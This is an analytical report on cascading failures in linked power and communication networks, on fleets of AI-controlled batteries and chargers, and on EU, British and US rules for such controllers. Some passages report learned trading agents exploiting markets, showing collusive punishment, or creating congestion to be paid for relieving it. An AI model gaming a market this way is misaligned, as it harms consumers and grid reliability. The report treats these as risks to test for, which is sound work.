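*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other. A node fails at once if its partner fails or if either of them is cut off from the largest connected cluster.

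For random networks with an average of four connections per node, their formulas predict that a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes. Two interdependent networks collapse abruptly after losing about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work together, and just after it, practically none do.

Italy's blackout of September 2003 is the standard example of a cascade between networks that depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) attributes it to the coupling between the power and communication networks, because power stations shut down after losing their communication servers. But the collapse in the paper's model depends on a strict rule that a node can't work outside the largest connected cluster. A real power station may keep supplying a small area cut off from the rest of the grid,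 and a communication site may run on batteries.

Brummitt and colleagues found that some coupling between networks helps. They used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load and each node can hold only a limited number. An overfull node passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then overflow too. The researchers applied the model to two connected power grids in the south-eastern United States and to simplified random networks.

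In the random networks, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb extra load. With more links the chance rose again, because the neighbour also sent load back and the whole system could hold more load. A moderate number of links helps because they pass on load rather than immediate failure. The study concerns connections between grids, so it provides little evidence about a control network. Its model also moves load only to adjacent nodes, whereas most of the outages in Dobson and colleagues' records did not spread that way.

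In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) modelled a communication network that helps control the grid. They simulated a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and connected a varying share of them to a control centre. When lines became overloaded, the centre calculated the best reductions in generation and demand and sent commands to every node it could still reach. They then disabled 5% of the nodes at random.

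More coupling made the grid more robust both when the communication equipment had reliable backup power and when communication nodes could fail after losing their power supply. It made the grid less robust only in a third version of the model, in which generators and customers disconnected as soon as their communication node failed. When Korkali and colleagues ran a model like Buldyrev and colleagues' on the same grid, they again found that no coupling was best.

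| Model | What a link between the networks does | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Passes on failure at once | Earlier, abrupt collapse |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Passes on load | Helps up to a point, then harms |
| Korkali and colleagues, first two versions | Carries measurements and commands | Helps |
| Korkali and colleagues, third version | Carries commands and passes on failure at once | Harms |

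*Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) shows that mutual dependence between the two networks can cause cascading failures, but that a suitable control policy can limit the damage. It also shows that power-flow equations are essential for studying these cascades.

Korkali and colleagues have the better argument for ordinary grid control, because their model includes both the physics of the grid and the purpose of the communication network. A home battery that continues with a safe local rule when its cloud service fails is like the first two versions of their model, while one that shuts down is like the third.

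Their result doesn't easily apply to AI agents that trade. The control centre in the model has correct measurements and one goal, and it can calculate the best response for the whole grid. Competing agents that share a price signal are also linked by communication, but each pursues its own profit. The simulation also doesn't consider that the centre could send thousands of devices the same wrong command.

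### What NERC knows about aggregators

FERC opened the regional US electricity markets to aggregators of distributed energy resources in 2020 with Order No. 2222. Under the order, a market can't set a minimum fleet size above 100 kW, and one fleet can combine different technologies.

NERC's *BPS Reliability Perspectives for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregators* (2022) notes that an aggregator may be able to change some or all of its inverters' settings, and that its control logic may change in real time. NERC's working group wanted operators' models to reflect such a change when it occurs, which is much more demanding than a comparison every 24 months.

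The group also warned that aggregators could affect which single failure counts as the most severe on a whole interconnected grid. For example, if one company's software controlled 4,000 MW in continental Europe, a fault in it could cause a loss larger than the 3,000 MW reference incident. Aggregators could also complicate the emergency schemes that disconnect customers when frequency falls, because a relay that cuts off a street also cuts off any batteries there that are supplying power.

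In 2022, NERC had no direct way to require aggregators to help with any of this, because its standards bind only the types of company in its "functional model", which did not include aggregators. The modelling standard that FERC approved in 2026 requires distribution companies, generator owners and others to supply data, but doesn't list aggregators. Under the arrangement described in the 2022 paper, aggregators would send details to the local distribution company, which would pass on a summary. But one aggregator can operate in several distribution companies' areas, and a separate summary for each area might not show that the same software runs in all of them.

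*Reducing DER Variability and Uncertainty Impacts on the Bulk Power System*, a follow-up paper from NERC, shows that the group had little data, since it surveyed more than 100 of its members and received six replies. The paper identifies one advantage of aggregators, which is that they have to keep track of the devices they control. Planners may therefore learn more about a battery in a fleet than about one that nobody aggregates. EPRI research cited in the paper found that combined models of small devices are adequate in most cases. That is reassuring for devices with known settings, but it can't settle whether the models are adequate for fleets whose software changes while they operate.

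NERC now supports a central registry of these devices. Harkness (2026), NERC's director of engineering, wrote to the standards body NAESB that such a registry could track the devices' combined capabilities, configurations and controls. If it also recorded each device's software supplier and version, planners could then add "all devices with this version" to their list of contingencies. NERC's *Transmission and Distribution Collaboration Strategies* says that operators also need to monitor the effects of aggregators in real time.

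There is still time to set this up, at least in Texas. Henry's *DERs in the ERCOT Interconnection* reports 7,230 MW of small generators and batteries there at the end of 2025, but the aggregated fleets in ERCOT's pilot had recently reached only 241 MW. If a fault switched off all these fleets, the grid would lose far less power than if a large power station failed. But the pilot has grown rapidly, and devices outside it can still share settings without an aggregator.

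Even complete records of past behaviour would not be enough to assess controllers that change. If a shared failure hasn't occurred in T years, planners can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/T per year. To show with the same confidence that it happens less than once every 20 years on average, they would need 60 years without a failure or a change to the software. Each update that changes how a controller responds makes the earlier record less useful. Planners therefore need to test the controllers in simulation rather than wait for experience to accumulate.

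NERC has treated AI mainly as a tool for operators. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy, focuses on AI's potential benefits for reliability. In its separate work on aggregators, NERC raises concerns about control logic that changes in real time, and these concerns apply equally to AI agents.

### Simulating the grid, the market and the controllers together

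A joint simulation would repeat a simple loop. The controllers observe prices and grid conditions and choose their actions, the grid model calculates the resulting flows, voltage and frequency, and the market model sets new prices. Recent studies have each built part of this:

| Study | Grid | Market | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albustami and Taha (2025) | Voltage and relays on up to 2,000 nodes | None | Fixed rules |
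| Bruninx and colleagues (2026) | Belgium's total imbalance, minute by minute | Reserves and imbalance price | Fixed rules |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) | Line limits between seven locations | A price at each location | Learned policies |
| Pan and colleagues (2026) | Local trading and, separately, a congested line | Local prices and payments for relieving congestion | Learned policies |

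The first study could show a voltage cascade but not the trading that might trigger it. The last two could show agents learning to exploit a market, but they couldn't show how frequency responds in the seconds after the agents all change their output.

Combining simulations of learning agents with simulations of grid disturbances is difficult because agents learn slowly and disturbances unfold quickly. In the experiment with mixed car-charging programs, the more advanced learners needed about 500 simulated days to gain an advantage. Each car made one decision every 15 minutes, or 48,000 over that period. A dynamic simulation with 5-millisecond steps would need 8.6 billion steps to cover the same period.

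A practical compromise is to train the agents in a market model, stop their learning, and then place them in a dynamic simulation of the few minutes around selected disturbances. This could reveal, for example, that they all stop charging when a power station fails and the price jumps. It would miss strategies that agents learn from the disturbances.

The compromise also requires access to the agents, and companies have good reason to protect their trading software. They could give the planner a sealed program that accepts measurements and returns actions without revealing how it works, but someone would still have to run the competitors' programs together. The new US modelling standard already allows custom models alongside those in standard software libraries, though it doesn't require aggregators to provide any.

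## Rules for AI controllers on the grid

Companies have little reason to submit their trading software to a joint simulation unless a rule requires it. The EU, Britain and the United States have all begun to regulate AI or remote control in the electricity sector, but they mostly ask each company to examine its own system rather than how it interacts with other companies' controllers.

### The EU AI Act

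The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its main safety duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists among the high-risk uses AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity".

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. For systems in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system already on the market by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, but it is unclear how much retraining of an existing controller would count as a significant change.

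The act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, or people and property, but that it does not need in order to function. One example is a monitor for water pressure. The preamble also excludes software that only executes rules written by people. On the most natural reading, the act would treat grid controllers as follows:

| Controller | High-risk? | Reason |
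|---|---|---|
| Learned policy that disconnects equipment to protect the grid | Probably | Its purpose is protection |
| Home battery optimiser | Probably not | Its purpose is to lower a bill |
| Trading agent | Probably not | Its purpose is profit |
| Inverter with a fixed trip threshold | No | It is not AI under the act |

A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading, because the act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people or property, as the failure of a 4,000 MW fleet might. But the classification depends on what each system is for, so a battery optimiser does not become a safety component just because many homes use it.

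Providers of the few grid controllers that do qualify as high-risk would have a duty close to joint testing. After selling a system, they must monitor it and, "where relevant", analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But this analysis comes after the system is in use, and a provider has no right to see a competitor's software. Providers must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

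Unlike this report, the act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and that can spread through the many products built on them. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A hundred thousand batteries that oscillate under small learned policies would therefore not count as a systemic risk under the act. If household agents from many companies all used one large language model, its developer would have to assess the model's risks but would probably not know how many megawatts those agents controlled.

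### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, addresses AI that controls batteries. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), it warns that a poor implementation could shut equipment down inappropriately and possibly start a cascade. Ofgem asks companies to consider how a failure would affect the wider system.

Ofgem's AI guidance describes good practice and is not binding. Ofgem considers the existing regulations appropriate for AI. It wrote the guidance for current AI capabilities and did not try to anticipate changes to the whole energy system. Large fleets of competing agents would be such a change.

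Ofgem's technical advice is sound for a single system. Ofgem accepts that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", so it recommends safeguards around them, such as conventional protection equipment or a second, different AI component that checks the first. Its advice on trading is harder to follow. Ofgem says companies should keep evidence that they have tested their AI for breaches of competition law, but a company that tests its bidding agent alone has no rival for the agent to collude with. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found signs of punishment only when they ran several generators together and forced one to deviate.

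Ofgem has also proposed a 12-month pilot of a "technical sandbox", a controlled environment where companies could test AI before using it on the grid. If enough companies volunteered, the sandbox would be a natural place to run several companies' controllers at once.

Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult for a technology that changes so fast. The trade association Energy UK (2025) thought even the draft guidance was too prescriptive. It wanted "could be" in place of "should be", and objected to an expectation that companies appoint an AI officer. In the current guidance, companies are asked only to consider the benefits of having one.

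### Britain's licence for load controllers

From March 2028, companies will need a licence to send instructions to household appliances such as car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries, according to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), the British energy department's response to a consultation. Applications open in March 2027, subject to Parliament. The requirement depends on what a company controls, so it should apply equally whether the company uses fixed rules, optimisers or learned policies.

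One condition, the "load control check", requires a company to assess how its instructions could affect the appliances and the wider electricity system. Of the 25 respondents who commented on it, 14 agreed with the wording and six disagreed. Some objected that they cannot see network conditions or what other companies' systems are doing. The government replied that companies need only consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps, and that it will not hold them responsible for matters beyond their reasonable control.

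The main problem is that companies don't know each other's plans. A company may know that starting 100 MW of chargers at 02:00 would do no harm, but have no way to know that nine competitors plan to do the same. The system operator could combine the plans if companies had to send them in advance, as Fingrid intends to try with owners of large boilers.

Licensed companies must also join the grid codes, the technical rulebooks for the transmission and local networks. The government does not intend to add requirements specific to these companies to the codes, because it thinks the bodies that manage the codes are better placed to do so. Those bodies could introduce a joint test, but this decision does not require them to.

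The planned exemptions may matter more. DESNZ wants to exempt companies that control load for the customer's benefit rather than to provide services to grid operators or wholesale traders. An app that only shifts demand to the cheapest hours could qualify, even though half a million cars using such apps could cause the midnight jump in demand. Car chargers already have a random delay to soften this jump, but home batteries do not. In August 2026 the government was still consulting on the wording of the exemptions.

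*Large load controllers*, a government policy paper from March 2026, describes planned changes to British law that would require a company that can control 300 MW or more of appliances to maintain the cyber security of its systems and report incidents that significantly affect its service. About 43,000 car chargers of 7 kW would reach this threshold. In the paper's example, malware disables a company controlling 500 MW and causes a sudden drop in demand. The same duties would apply to intermediaries that can alter a regulated company's signals, which could include software suppliers.

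The licence imposes cyber security duties on smaller companies, which have 18 months from March 2028 to show that they comply. But four companies that each control 290 MW of appliances could use the same faulty software. If it switched all the appliances on together, demand would jump by 1,160 MW, more than the 1,000 MW loss that Britain's reserves covered on the day of the 2019 outage.

### The United States

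Federal law limits NERC's mandatory standards to the bulk power system, which excludes the local distribution networks where most home batteries and car chargers connect. States regulate those networks. NERC might be able to register large aggregators as users of the bulk system, much as it is preparing to register large data centres. Even then, its standards would probably bind the aggregators and not the manufacturers of home batteries.

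The Energy Department has studied AI risk but has not turned the results into rules for controllers. A 2023 presidential order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The department's April 2024 assessment grouped the risks into four categories: unintended failures of AI, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromised software supply chains. The last category could include a faulty update that reaches many fleets, but none covers controllers that work properly and overcorrect together. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

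New York has gone further in collecting information. On 17 September 2026, its regulators opened an inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) calls this requirement one of the first of its kind in the country.

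*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI. None of these controls grid equipment, but the regulators could learn from repeated reports when utilities start letting AI control it. They could also ask each utility which software controls the fleets connected to its network. The answers would begin to show where one supplier's product runs under several companies' names.

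### Proposals for making AI on the grid more resilient

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to running the grid while few safeguards exist. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and acquired cyber security problems that they still struggle with. They expect automation to leave people fewer chances to intervene, and note that AI itself depends on electricity and communications. They want governments and companies to apply established practices for making new technology resilient before AI is too deeply embedded to change, because later corrections could be prohibitively expensive.

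The history of solar inverters supports the Carnegie agenda's argument about timing. Choosing a different threshold for Germany's 50.2 Hz rule in 2005 would have cost almost nothing compared with the later retrofit. But the agenda covers all critical infrastructure, so a grid operator would still have to turn it into requirements for batteries and chargers.

Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, separately calls for stress tests to ensure that a failure in one component does not spread into a system-wide outage. He means the digital infrastructure that AI runs on. The same idea could apply to the equipment that AI controls, along with several other measures that regulators have considered:

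| Measure | Closest rule or proposal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Register of controllers | NERC supports a registry of small devices; the AI Act requires national registration of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | The EU registers would probably omit home optimisers and trading agents |
| Incident reports | The AI Act and Britain's planned 300 MW rule | Swings that do not interrupt service may go unreported |
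| Limits on the rate of change | TenneT's withdrawn proposal; PJM's plans for data centres | The combined change grows with the number of fleets |
| Varied suppliers | Ofgem suggests different AI components within one system | No limit on one supplier's share of the grid |
| Joint tests | Ofgem's proposed sandbox could host them | Companies would not have to take part |

A limit on one supplier's share has a partial precedent. ENTSO-E limited Germany to 3,160 MW of small generators with critical frequency settings, close to the 3,000 MW reference incident. A similar rule could limit how many megawatts run on one version of a controller.

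### How a joint test could work

A system operator could start with a test that doesn't require companies to reveal their software. The operator would send each fleet the same simulated shortage and price, record how many megawatts the fleet supplies and how late, and add up the responses. For example, ten fleets that each supply 15 MW in response to a 100 MW shortage have a combined loop gain of 1.5, which is unstable if they all respond one step late.

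For controllers that follow fixed rules, the operator can test each one separately and add up the responses. This can also work for optimisers if the test covers enough different prices and battery charge levels. Learned policies may respond to one another, so the operator has to run them in the same simulation. With ten fleets, this takes 11 runs for each disturbance, one with all the fleets and ten in which one fleet at a time departs from its usual behaviour. Testing every group of two or more fleets would take 1,013 runs.

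Software updates would require more testing, but the amount is manageable. If each of the ten companies changed its software monthly and the operator repeated the 11 runs after every update, the operator would need 1,320 runs a year for each disturbance. At one minute per run, that is 22 hours of computing. The operator would find it harder to get the current version from every company and to choose disturbances that expose a problem.

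### The case against new rules

Respondents to the British licence consultation raised the main practical objections. Some argued that compulsory membership of several codes would burden small companies and deter new ones, especially since the codes were not designed for this kind of business. Delay would also postpone savings. The government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible household demand by 2030, partly to avoid building expensive power stations and network capacity, and estimates that smart charging can save a driver £330 a year. If rules keep these fleets small, the grid will also have less equipment that could help in a shortage.

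The evidence on compliance costs is less worrying. Eighteen respondents answered a question about the licence's management and financial duties, and none identified significant costs for the core requirements. Of the ten respondents who commented on the government's cost estimates for cyber security, seven accepted them and two thought them too low. But most respondents on cyber security costs described themselves as large, so their answers are weak evidence about start-ups. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for joint tests.

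A more fundamental objection is that technical connection standards are enough, whatever software controls the connected device. Several respondents to the consultation took a milder view and preferred to leave technical requirements to existing codes and standards.

The claim holds for sudden disturbances in which each device's correct behaviour is known in advance. An inverter that rides through a voltage dip helps the grid whether a timer or a language model scheduled its operation. Engineers can test this response in a laboratory without seeing the company's trading software, and the standard does not need rewriting whenever AI improves. Such a standard would have prevented much of the trouble with solar inverters and data centres. But the protection has to sit where the controlling software cannot change it and a firmware update cannot undo it, as one did in California.

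Connection standards are not enough when the danger depends on how many devices respond, as with the two neighbouring inverters in Vermont. A standard can set a lower slope, but the safe limit changes whenever another inverter connects to the line.

They also miss harmful strategies that stay within every technical limit, such as creating congestion to get paid for relieving it. If a joint test reveals such a strategy, changing the payment rule may be cheaper than trying to control the software.
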